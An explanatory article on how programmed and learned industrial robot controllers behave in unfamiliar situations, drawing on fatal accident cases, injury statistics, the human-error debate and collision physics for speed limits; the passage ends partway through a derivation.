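# How robots behave in unfamiliar situations, and why powerful machines are dangerous when they do

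## What does it mean for a robot to be in an unfamiliar situation?

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves objects or tools under computer control. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Because the robot is reprogrammable, the same arm can weld car doors one year and stack sacks of flour the next. Its software covers a limited set of cases, whether a person wrote it or a computer fitted it to data. Loosely speaking, a robot is in an unfamiliar situation when the world around it falls outside those cases.

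Robots are now common enough for this to matter in many workplaces. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the figure of seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year. China installed 354,000 of them (59%), the United States almost 38,500 and Japan about 36,200. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal*, and Germany's is 469. These figures exclude service robots, such as the machines that carry goods around warehouses and hospitals. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025.

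### A palletising cell

A robot works at the end of a food factory's packing line. Cardboard boxes of about 15 kilograms arrive on a roller conveyor. The robot lifts them one at a time and stacks them on a wooden pallet, eight to a layer and five layers high. A worker then opens a gate, wheels the full pallet out and leaves an empty one in its place. Engineers call the robot and everything around it a cell, in this case a palletising cell.

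The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) divides a robot system into four main components in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual for inspectors. The manipulator is the arm. The end-effector is whatever the arm carries at its tip, here a gripper that holds boxes by suction. The control system is the computer with its power supply and sensors, and the teach pendant is a portable device that a worker uses to program the arm. Electric motors drive the joints, as in most industrial robots, and compressed air often powers the gripper.

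The cell has few sensors and no camera. A light beam across the end of the conveyor detects a waiting box, a pressure switch in the gripper detects suction, and an encoder in each joint measures its angle. A fence two metres high surrounds everything the arm can reach. Its gate has an interlock, a switch wired to stop the robot when the gate opens. The interlock is a safety function, meaning a part of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk, and it acts regardless of what the stacking program is doing.

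### How a programmed robot works

To set up the cell, a programmer takes the teach pendant, steps inside the fence and steers the arm to the places it will need: above the conveyor, down at the box, above the pallet, and down at the first corner. At each one, the programmer presses a key and the controller stores the position. OSHA advises moving the arm no faster than 250 millimetres per second during this work, because the programmer may be standing within its reach. The program calculates the other 39 places on the pallet from the first corner and the dimensions of a box.

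Conditions in the program determine when the arm moves from one position to another. If the light beam detects a box and the gripper is empty, the arm goes to the pick-up position. If suction does not build up within half a second, the arm stops and a lamp comes on. A real program has many more such lines, but each one tests a signal and then starts a motion or stops the arm.

Between two stored positions the controller computes a path and cuts it into very small steps, each of which gives every joint a commanded angle. Hundreds of times a second or more, it compares that angle with the one the encoder measures and sets the motor's torque (its turning force) from the difference. In its simplest form the rule is:

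torque = K₁ × (commanded angle − measured angle) + K₂ × (commanded speed − measured speed)

The constants K₁ and K₂ are large because the arm has to stay on its path whether or not the gripper holds a heavy box. The rule has no term for why a joint lags behind. A stiff bearing, a jammed box and a person's shoulder all widen the gap, and the motor pushes harder against each until it reaches its limit or a monitoring function stops it.

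OSHA describes the movement of such a machine as predictable if the objects it handles and its environment stay constant, and adds that any change in either can affect what it does. If a new supplier delivers boxes three centimetres taller than the old ones, the arm will descend to the stored height and crush the first box, even though every component is working properly. The machine can also surprise people while running its program normally, because programs often contain motions that run only rarely, and one program can call another that has different speeds and positions. If the arm swings over to a cleaning station after every fiftieth pallet, that motion is a routine part of the program, but a worker who has watched the cell for only an hour won't expect it.

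### How a learned controller works

A learned controller, or policy, replaces the stored positions and written conditions with a single mathematical function, usually a neural network, that takes in sensor readings and outputs motions. The function has a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to data. The motors often work as before, but they now follow commands from the policy.

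One way to obtain the data is imitation. People repeatedly steer the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the motions. Training then adjusts the policy's numbers until its output for each recorded image is close to what the human did. A policy that has already learned from other robots' data can need surprisingly few demonstrations. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, used a publicly available policy called π₀, which completed no tasks in their preliminary tests. Before running their experiments, they trained it further on 20 remote-controlled demonstrations of picking up and placing objects. A related policy, π₀-FAST, had some success on the same set-up without extra training.

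Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and engineers mostly do it in simulation, where a dropped box does no damage. The policy starts with roughly random motions. A scoring rule adds points for each box that ends up on the simulated pallet and deducts points for each one that falls, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards the motions that scored well. After millions of attempts, engineers transfer the policy to a real arm. Simulated friction and cardboard only approximate the real thing, so the policy is in a slightly unfamiliar situation from its first minute of work. To reduce this problem, engineers often vary weights, friction and lighting at random during training, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range.

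The most ambitious policies today are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction. Rajaprakash and colleagues write the basic step as a_t ~ π(· | o_t, l). At time t, the policy π receives the current image o_t and the instruction l, for example "stack the boxes with their labels facing out", and produces a probability for each possible action. It samples the action a_t from these probabilities, and the robot carries it out. The action changes the scene, the policy receives a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

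Suppose the factory installs cameras and a policy of this kind in its palletising cell. The policy was trained on 2,000 demonstrations, which the demonstrators recorded on weekday mornings, with brown boxes, the ceiling lights on and the gate shut. The training distribution is the range of situations in those recordings and how often each occurs. Frequency is part of the definition because a single crushed box among 2,000 sound ones has very little effect on the policy during training. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the situations the robot meets in use. An input is out-of-distribution if the training data covers it barely or not at all.

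Some of these shifts look trivial to a person. Rajaprakash and colleagues write that such policies often fail after small changes, including clutter, different lighting, new objects, a different starting position for the robot and a reworded instruction. In their simulated tests, they added objects that neither changed the task nor blocked the arm. The programmed version of the palletising robot has no camera, so these objects would not have affected it.

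### How far learned controllers have reached factories

IFR gives no separate count of robots with learned controllers, so we have to piece together their spread from companies' announcements. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a model that controls a robot's whole body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Its successor followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The successor now controls the arms and hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots take metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needs them.

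Google reported a 96% success rate for this pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because, as 宋 (2026) points out in the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the project is still a proof of concept and the companies have not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. If so, the model withstood a distribution shift after some weeks of additional training.

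Warehouses are somewhat further along. The Polish company Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model at paying customers' sites and says that robot-caused calls for human help have fallen by about half (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Expectations for the near future vary. Executives of Agibot, which sells humanoid robots, told China Daily that such machines would move from technical trials to large-scale commercial use this year (*Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids in the headlines. For now, most robots are still programmed, and learned controllers are a recent development that a few companies are using seriously.

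### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

Engineers, machine-learning researchers and safety inspectors can all describe a situation as unfamiliar and mean different things.

For a programmer, an unfamiliar situation is one that nobody foresaw when writing the program. No condition in the program tests for it, so the robot carries on with whichever motion its signals trigger. For a machine-learning researcher, it is one that falls outside the distribution of the training data (out-of-distribution), whether or not anybody foresaw it. For an inspector, it is one that falls outside the conditions under which people judged the cell safe to run. Before production starts, the company that installs the cell tests it on site, and the factory verifies the result. OSHA describes this acceptance test as confirming that the equipment performs as expected with the site's power supply, connected machines and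 environment. The employer should then repeat performance tests periodically to check that the conditions of use still match those at installation. The approval applies to a particular box weight, speed and fence position.

A situation can be unfamiliar in some of these senses but not others, as when a person is inside the fence. The safety engineer foresaw this in detail, which is why there is a fence and an interlock. But the stacking program has no code for dealing with people. If someone climbs over the fence, the gate stays shut, so the interlock doesn't trigger and the arm keeps stacking boxes. The learned controller would not necessarily do better. Its demonstrators worked with the gate shut and nobody inside, so a camera image with a person in it is out-of-distribution, and the policy's output is unpredictable. Whether the approved conditions include the person depends on the operating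 mode. Nobody may be within reach of the arm during automatic operation, but a trained programmer may stand in the same spot while teaching it at reduced speed.

Other changes to the cell affect the approval and the two kinds of controller differently. If the boxes are now bright red, the approval still holds and the programmed robot is unaffected, but the learned controller faces a shift. If the factory switches to 30-kilogram boxes that look just like the old ones, the camera images stay the same and both kinds of controller start their usual motion, but the approval may no longer apply. A heavier load can lengthen the distance the arm travels before it stops, so the fence may now be too close. OSHA asks employers to check both stopping performance and safety distances for this reason.

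The distinction helps in reading manufacturers' claims. When a company reports success with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms, it normally means that those objects or rooms were not in the robot's training data. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has assessed the robot for use around people in those rooms.

### Failure, hazard and risk

A robot can succeed even when its input is unfamiliar. The Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots on household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour.

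The same pattern can be inferred from experiments by Rajaprakash and colleagues, who tested programs that raise an alarm when a policy is heading for failure. For comparison, they also scored a dummy alarm that predicts failure every time. The score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, so for the dummy it equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the proportion of runs that fail. The dummy scored 0.73 for π₀ on a real arm, which makes p about 0.58. Roughly four in ten runs therefore succeeded, despite new objects, clutter and altered lighting. These were laboratory tests, and the proportion would differ elsewhere.

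A failure isn't always dangerous. When the palletising robot drops a box inside its fence, the factory loses a box of biscuits and some minutes of production. Injuries that happen without any failure deserve more attention. For example, an arm that strikes a person who climbed the fence is following its path accurately. OSHA warns that a change in the process can lead to unexpected reactions "even if everything is working as designed and validated". Counting a robot's errors is therefore a poor way to measure how dangerous it is.

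Safety engineers start with hazards, which are possible sources of harm. A robot's moving arm is a hazard because it can strike someone. The gap between the arm and a fence post is another, because the arm can crush a person against the post. A box that flies out of the gripper, a burst air hose and a live cable are hazards too. The risk from a hazard combines how severe the injury would be with how likely it is. A gripper that pinches a fingertip every few months and an arm that might crush a chest once in many centuries both pose risks, but the two are hard to compare.

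Severity depends on more than the robot's size. OSHA notes that even harmless-looking robots that lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. A small arm holding a blade is one example. The probability of harm depends on how often a person comes within reach, how likely the arm is to make a harmful movement at that moment, and whether the person can get out of the way. An unfamiliar situation mostly affects how likely the arm is to make a harmful movement. The fence reduces how often people come within reach, but it doesn't change the arm's weight or speed.

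## What do conventional industrial robots do when something unexpected happens?

A programmed robot responds to an unexpected event only if the event changes a signal that its program or safety circuits check. If someone enters a palletising cell without opening the gate, the controller does not respond until the person interrupts the light beam that detects boxes, in which case the program treats them as a box, or until their body holds back one of the robot's joints.

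### How clearing a jam can start the arm

Suppose a box with a torn flap catches on the side of the conveyor, half a metre short of the light beam. The program keeps the arm waiting above the conveyor until the beam detects a box. It doesn't register the delay as a fault, so no lamp comes on. After a few minutes a worker notices that the pallet isn't filling up. The opening where the boxes pass through the fence is wide enough to lean through, so the worker leaves the gate shut, leans in and pulls the box free. The box rolls forward and interrupts the beam, and the arm starts to move.

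The beam now detects a box and the gripper is empty, so both parts of the start condition hold. The wait has lasted four minutes instead of the usual four seconds, but the program doesn't check for that. Every component has worked correctly, but the worker's head is in the way as the arm descends to the stored pick-up position at full speed.

The controller moves the commanded angle along the planned path whether or not the joint keeps up. For example, suppose a joint should be turning at 60 degrees per second, and its motor reaches maximum torque when the joint lags by one degree. If something blocks the joint completely, the lag reaches one degree in a sixtieth of a second, and from then on the motor pushes as hard as it can.

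Most modern controllers eventually stop the motion. One common check stops the robot when the lag exceeds a fixed limit, and another when the motor draws too much current, since current rises with torque. More refined versions calculate how much current the motion should need with the load the arm is carrying, and stop the arm or back it off when the measured current is well above that. All of these limits need a margin, because a heavy box or cold grease also raises the current, and a robot that stopped each time would be useless in production. The arm therefore pushes briefly before it stops. Brakes then usually lock the joints, which keeps the arm from falling but can also leave it pressed against whatever it has hit.

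### Why a stopped robot looks switched off

The worker at the conveyor could easily have believed that the robot was off. An arm waiting for a signal stands as still as one without power, and electric motors make little noise while they hold a position. Nobody can tell by looking at the arm what event will set it moving again.

| Why the arm is standing still | What sets it moving again |
|---|---|
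| The program is waiting for a box | Anything that interrupts the light beam |
| A fault, such as missing suction, has stopped the program | On some machines, a person clears the fault and presses a reset button; on others, removing the cause is enough |
| The gate is open | Someone closes the gate and presses reset outside the fence |
| A worker has cut off the power and padlocked the switch, a procedure called lockout | That worker removes the padlock and someone starts the cell |

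Only lockout protects a person inside the robot's work area from both a stray signal and a colleague at the control panel, and only if the machine holds no stored energy. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes several deaths that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and its state partners investigated. In all of them the robot still had power, and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. In one, a worker had climbed on top of a robot at an injection moulding machine to look for maintenance tools when the machine automatically began its next cycle.

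### Robots that carried on

The first robot-related death in the United States happened in January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan. Robert Williams, aged 25, had entered the third level of a storage area where a robotic system fetched parts. According to Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals, he went in to investigate a malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part himself because the one-ton robot was working too slowly. The robot's arm struck him on the head and the robot kept working, so the blow evidently didn't meet any condition that would have stopped it. Layne writes that half an hour passed before anyone found him.

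A death at a die-casting plant in July 1984 is much better documented. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe NIOSH's investigation, which began about a month later. They call it the first publicly documented case in the country, so they evidently did not know of the Michigan death or did not count it. A hydraulic robot took hot castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank to cool and placed them in a press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate stood around the robot, but left a gap of 81 centimetres at one end and 48 at the other. A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience went in through a gap or past the rails while the robot was running. He had an air hose with him, and his colleagues thought he might have wanted to clean scrap metal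 off the floor.

The rear end of an industrial robot swung round and pinned a man against a steel post. The company had installed this "safety pole" to block the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest because the program had not reached the end of its path. The operator of the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Several attempts to move the robot with its teach pendant failed, and the director of manufacturing then freed the man with a pendant from another robot. The man died five days later.

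The coroner found no visible signs of crushing and the X-rays showed no damage, which suggests that the sustained pressure did more harm than the first impact. If so, a function that reversed the robot when it hit an obstacle might have saved him. Sanderson and colleagues suggested such a function, and one American robot manufacturer had already developed one.

### Sensors that set off a motion

In other accidents, the victim unknowingly started a stationary machine. Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) describes one at a meat-packing plant where conveyors carried boxed meat to a storage carousel. When a box interrupted a light beam near the end of an inbound conveyor, a platform weighing about 136 kilograms moved up or down to collect it. In June 1999, while a mechanic was repairing a neighbouring conveyor, a 23-year-old machine operator stepped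 onto the inbound conveyor, apparently to get a better view of the work. His foot interrupted the beam as a box would have, and the platform descended 3 to 4.5 metres and struck him on the head.

The mechanic had switched off the conveyor under repair, but not the carousel and the platform, whose power switch was on the floor below. These still had power but were not moving, so a person standing among the conveyors could have thought they were off too.

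OSHA gives an even simpler example in its manual for inspectors. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector restored the signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. Anyone who repairs a sensor inside a running cell faces the same danger, because the repair can restart the robot.

The same thing can happen with mobile machines. A water-bottling company in Washington State used driverless, laser-guided forklifts. When a forklift's safety sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until the obstacle was gone, then immediately resumed its task. In its manual, the manufacturer told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which meant the forklift would then need a manual reset. In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died under the raised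 forks of one of these forklifts. According to the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), investigators believe he reached under the forks to remove a strip of plastic wrapping without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered, and the forks came down once the plastic was gone.

The vehicle was designed on the assumption that it was safe to continue whenever it detected no obstacle. That assumption almost always holds for a pallet lying in its path, but a person clearing an obstacle will often be close to the machine when the obstacle disappears.

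In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong county, South Korea, killed a man when its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine. Silicon UK (2023), drawing on the Associated Press, quotes the head of investigations at the local police station, who described a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A second police official said that the robot's sensors detect boxes, and that security footage apparently showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. News outlets around the world ran headlines that the robot had mistaken the man for a box, but the official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

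If the official's account is correct, the robot's sensor was for boxes, and it detected a real one. To mistake a person for a box, the robot would have needed some way of representing people, or at least of sorting objects into kinds. The cell had nothing to stop the arm while a person stood within its reach. A more accurate box detector would not have prevented the death, although the headlines suggest that better recognition would have. This explanation is provisional, because the police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error when these statements appeared.

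### Restarts with someone still inside

Sometimes a colleague gives the start signal. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), a report for a Korean news site, describes an accident on 21 September 2026 at a food plant, also in Goseong county, that belongs to an affiliate of the Ottogi company. Staff were testing how a robotic palletiser stacked goods for export when it developed a fault. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everybody to leave the area, but a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying the goods on a pallet. Whoever restarted the machine did not notice him, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later. Police and the labour ministry are investigating whether the companies broke safety law.

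The plant had stopped the machine and ordered people out, roughly as a safety manual would require, but someone could still restart it while a person was inside. With lockout, each person who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch and keeps the key, so a safe restart doesn't depend on a head count.

An American case shows that an interlock alone may not fill this gap. In December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how a coworker, unaware that he was inside, reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old. The controller evidently had no information about whether he had left the enclosure.

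Similar deaths had occurred in Japanese factories by the early 1980s, and Sanderson and colleagues summarise four of them. One worker started a welding robot while another was still within its reach, and the robot pushed the second man into the fixture that held the workpieces. Another man restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and it crushed him against an industrial planer. The other two men had climbed over a fence or a conveyor while the robot was running. Robots changed a great deal between these accidents and the one in Goseong, but the first two deaths followed the same sequence of stop, entry and restart.

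Even someone who knows a robot is running can misjudge it. In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them so he could check the repair. He watched two complete cycles. During the third, he entered the cell and one of the robots came down on his head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces a case from OSHA's files. The file gives no reason why he went in.

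Other well-known accidents can't be confidently traced to a particular mechanism. In June 2015, a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a 22-year-old contractor on the team setting it up and crushed him against a metal plate. A company spokesman quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said the robot normally gripped and moved car parts in a closed-off area. It isn't clear from the public statements which signal or command started the motion.

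### What the injury studies found

Individual cases don't show how often robots kill workers. The best count of robot-related deaths at work in the United States is Layne's, which covers 1992 to 2017. It uses the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, inspection reports, news stories and other records of traumatic deaths at work. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read every hit and discarded those in which no robot had played a part.

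The final count was 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), the robot was described as hitting or catching the person while moving under its own power. Stationary robots account for 34 deaths and mobile ones, such as driverless forklifts, for seven. Maintenance was under way in 24 cases (58.5%). The task is recorded for 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

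Those 12 deaths are the cases in the statistics that most resemble the unfamiliar situations described above. A worker enters because a minor problem has interrupted normal production, and the robot is ready to resume it. The real number is probably higher, because many descriptions are too short to include what the victim was doing. Maintenance is recorded in 42% of cases up to 2004 and 73% of later ones. Layne thinks fuller record-keeping may explain part of this increase.

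The search may also have missed some deaths. It didn't include the word "manipulator", for instance, and some descriptions may not have mentioned that the machine was a robot. Layne believes 41 is an undercount for these reasons.

An older NIOSH keyword search of the same census found more deaths in fewer years, 61 between 1992 and 2015. Layne doesn't discuss the discrepancy, but the manual review probably explains much of it. Layne removed cases in which the description contained the word "robot" only because operating one was part of the dead person's regular job. The two figures therefore don't show that deaths fell, and Layne's 41 is better documented.

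Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths and look rather different. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents with 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents with 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The paper concludes that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet, which is much harder than detecting a whole person at a gate. The reports cover only states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, so they omit Michigan, which has its own agency and ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

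The largest collection comes from Ohio, where a state insurer covers about two-thirds of workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the insurer's claims for a long list of keywords. Three reviewers independently read each of the 2,399 hits and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of these were fairly minor, with only medical treatment and at most a week off work. One claim was for a death. Six were for people who could never work again, and those six accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

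Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with a robot doing something unexpected. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, but overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, caused 21%, and slips, trips and falls caused 11%. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims (19%). The study also classes three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but this figure is poor evidence about the safety of modern collaborative arms. The category included tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, and many of the claims date from before robots designed to work beside people were common.

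Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims with more than a week off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology contributed. This is plausible, since claims fell while the number of robots grew. But overall American workplace injury rates also fell considerably in these years. In addition, most very large employers insure themselves, so their claims never reach the state's database. If a company with many robots left the state scheme, the count would fall even if its factory were no safer.

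### The missing hours

None of the three studies can measure the risk of working near a robot, because that requires data on how many hours people spend near robots. Deaths in Layne's study stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that deaths per robot fell. However, a robot whose cell nobody enters for a month exposes people to far less danger than one that jams twice a day, and no national database records how often people enter cells.

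The lack of hours also limits what we can conclude about maintenance. Let m be the share of deaths that happen during maintenance and h the share of all hours near robots that people spend on it. An hour of maintenance is then more dangerous than an hour of other work by this factor:

relative risk = [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

With m = 0.585, the factor is about 27 if h = 0.05 but only 1.4 if h = 0.5. Both values of h are invented, and the calculation assumes that none of the remaining deaths happened during maintenance. In most factories h is probably closer to 0.05, because operators greatly outnumber mechanics, but nobody has measured it. The safest conclusion from Layne's figures is that most of the known deaths occurred during maintenance. We don't know how much maintenance raises the risk per hour.

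Earlier Swedish research included a count of robots, and Sanderson and colleagues cite a rate of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. In a separate series of 36 Swedish injuries, 15 happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation. Non-fatal accidents may therefore be distributed differently across these activities than deaths are.

Better accident descriptions would also help. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) criticizes American injury databases for having no standard code for robots and little detail on how an accident happened. A code for "caught in running equipment" doesn't show what signal restarted the machine, whether a fault had occurred beforehand or how often workers cleared the same fault, and these details would help prevent accidents.

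### Is it human error?

Companies and investigators often blame these accidents on the victim. Two days after the death in Baunatal, a Volkswagen spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error rather than a problem with the robot. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor in the die-casting death may have been the man's behaviour. Three weeks earlier, he had finished the robot manufacturer's training course, which warned against entering the robot's work area while it was running, and fellow workers had also warned him.

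This view has considerable merit. An employer can't design a robot cell to guard against everything a worker might do, and lockout, which is neither new nor technically difficult, would have prevented most of the deaths described here. In the Nebraska plant, the lockout procedure was posted on the conveyor. The company had trained the victim in it, with a practical demonstration and a written test, and had a record of dismissing workers who broke it. According to OSHA, the most common problem is that people get so used to a robot that they put themselves in a dangerous position while programming or repairing it.

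Clearing a jam is routine work, since conveyors often jam and sensors get dirty. At the bottling plant, employees told investigators that strips of plastic frequently set off the forklifts' alarms. The people who chose and ran the system could therefore expect workers to reach under the forks repeatedly. They could also expect that a worker in a hurry would eventually skip the emergency stop, because the manual called for it but the forklift restarted without it. After the accident, the investigators recommended more training and spot checks. A forklift that always waited for a manual reset after an obstacle would have addressed the problem more directly, but with many more interruptions.

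OSHA's guidance supports this reply. Its list of factors to consider when choosing a robot's safety system includes "possible worker errors" and both scheduled and unscheduled maintenance. The guidance also describes an approach that makes the machine's manufacturer and installer mainly responsible for providing safeguards, and only then the employer. It recognises that pressure from employers, and sometimes from workers themselves, to resume production leads people to miss steps in shutting down and restarting.

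The same guidance includes what is clearly the 1984 die-casting accident among its examples of past cases. OSHA lists as possible causes that the barrier allowed a worker to enter without stopping the robot, and that the safety pole stood where it created a crushing hazard. It doesn't list the worker's behaviour. The two federal bodies largely agree about what happened but name different causes, because Sanderson and colleagues looked for what the man could have done differently, while OSHA looked for what the cell's designers could have. Both explanations are true, but they lead to different remedies. Another lecture on staying outside might have failed with a man who had just attended a week-long course, whereas closing two gaps in the railing would have made it much harder for anyone to enter without stopping the robot. Sanderson and colleagues' own recommendations begin with complete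 fencing and interlocked gates. They also note that neither the victim nor the management had recognised the danger at the pole, which makes it difficult to call him careless about it.

Courts have also had to divide the blame. In the Michigan case, the family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer, part of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Litton later settled and tried to recover the money from Ford, claiming that Ford had failed to provide a safe workplace or train Williams properly (*Williams v Litton Systems, Inc*). The courts rejected the claim on grounds of contract and compensation law, so the rulings are little help in working out which company could have prevented the death. Once an insurance scheme like Ohio's has paid out, such limits on suing employers often leave the manufacturer as the main target.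 In July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook when it tried to load a trailer hitch where her head was. Her employer paid a fine of $7,000, and the lawsuit named only the makers and installers of the equipment (FindLaw (2017)).

Not every accident is foreseeable. A man who climbs a two-metre fence beside a running robot has defeated a reasonable precaution, and a higher fence might not have stopped him. For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues warn against treating barriers as a complete solution, and mention that some European countries were using fewer guards in the 1980s to avoid a false sense of security. But most of the workers in the cases above were cleaning sensors, tidying pallets or pulling out scraps of plastic. "Human error" is a weak explanation for those accidents because it considers only the last person who could have prevented them and ignores others who had months to do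 so.

The employers seem to have reached a similar conclusion afterwards. The meat-packing company put a protective grate around the access to its platform, and the die-casting company replaced its rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

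## Why does a powerful machine injure so badly when it moves wrongly?

A moving robot arm can knock a person away or trap them against something. ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls contact transient when the struck body part can recoil from the robot, and quasi-static when the robot can clamp it against another part of the cell. If the palletising arm hits a worker in the chest on an open floor, the worker stumbles backwards, but if the worker is standing in front of a fence post, the same motion squeezes their chest between the arm and the post.

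Several of the accidents above, including those at the die-casting plant, at Baunatal and at the vegetable-packing plant in Goseong county, involved clamping. In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) presumed that clamping largely explains why accidents with industrial robots are so often fatal. Layne's figures can't confirm this, because they group people the robot hit with people it caught, but the physics of a collision makes it very plausible.

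### From a pain limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body, and gives a formula for converting these limits into maximum speeds. Most of the specification is now in the current edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025). The limits are in an annex that offers non-binding guidance. They were moved there unchanged, according to the review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), which also derives the formula step by step.

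The model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The first mass is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass it presents at the point where it strikes. This is less than the arm's full weight because the parts near the base hardly move. ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple estimate:

effective mass of robot = ½ × mass of moving parts + payload

A light arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 15 kg, while a heavy arm with 900 kg of moving parts and a 50 kg load has one of 500 kg.

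The other mass is the person's, and it depends on which body part the robot hits. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, it uses 75 kg, the weight of a whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away. The spring represents the tissue at the point of contact, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of distance to compress it.

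At first contact, the robot is moving at speed v and the person is standing still. The tissue compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the person away, until both move at the same speed. The compression and the force are greatest at that moment. The peak force is the same whether the two then bounce apart or stay together.

Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed. Subtracting the kinetic energy of the two masses at that speed from the robot's original kinetic energy leaves the energy that went into the tissue:

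energy in tissue = ½ × m × v², where m = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

Here m is the combined mass of the pair, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two. A spring under a force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives a peak force of v × √(m × k), so the highest permitted speed is:

v_max = F_max / √(m × k)

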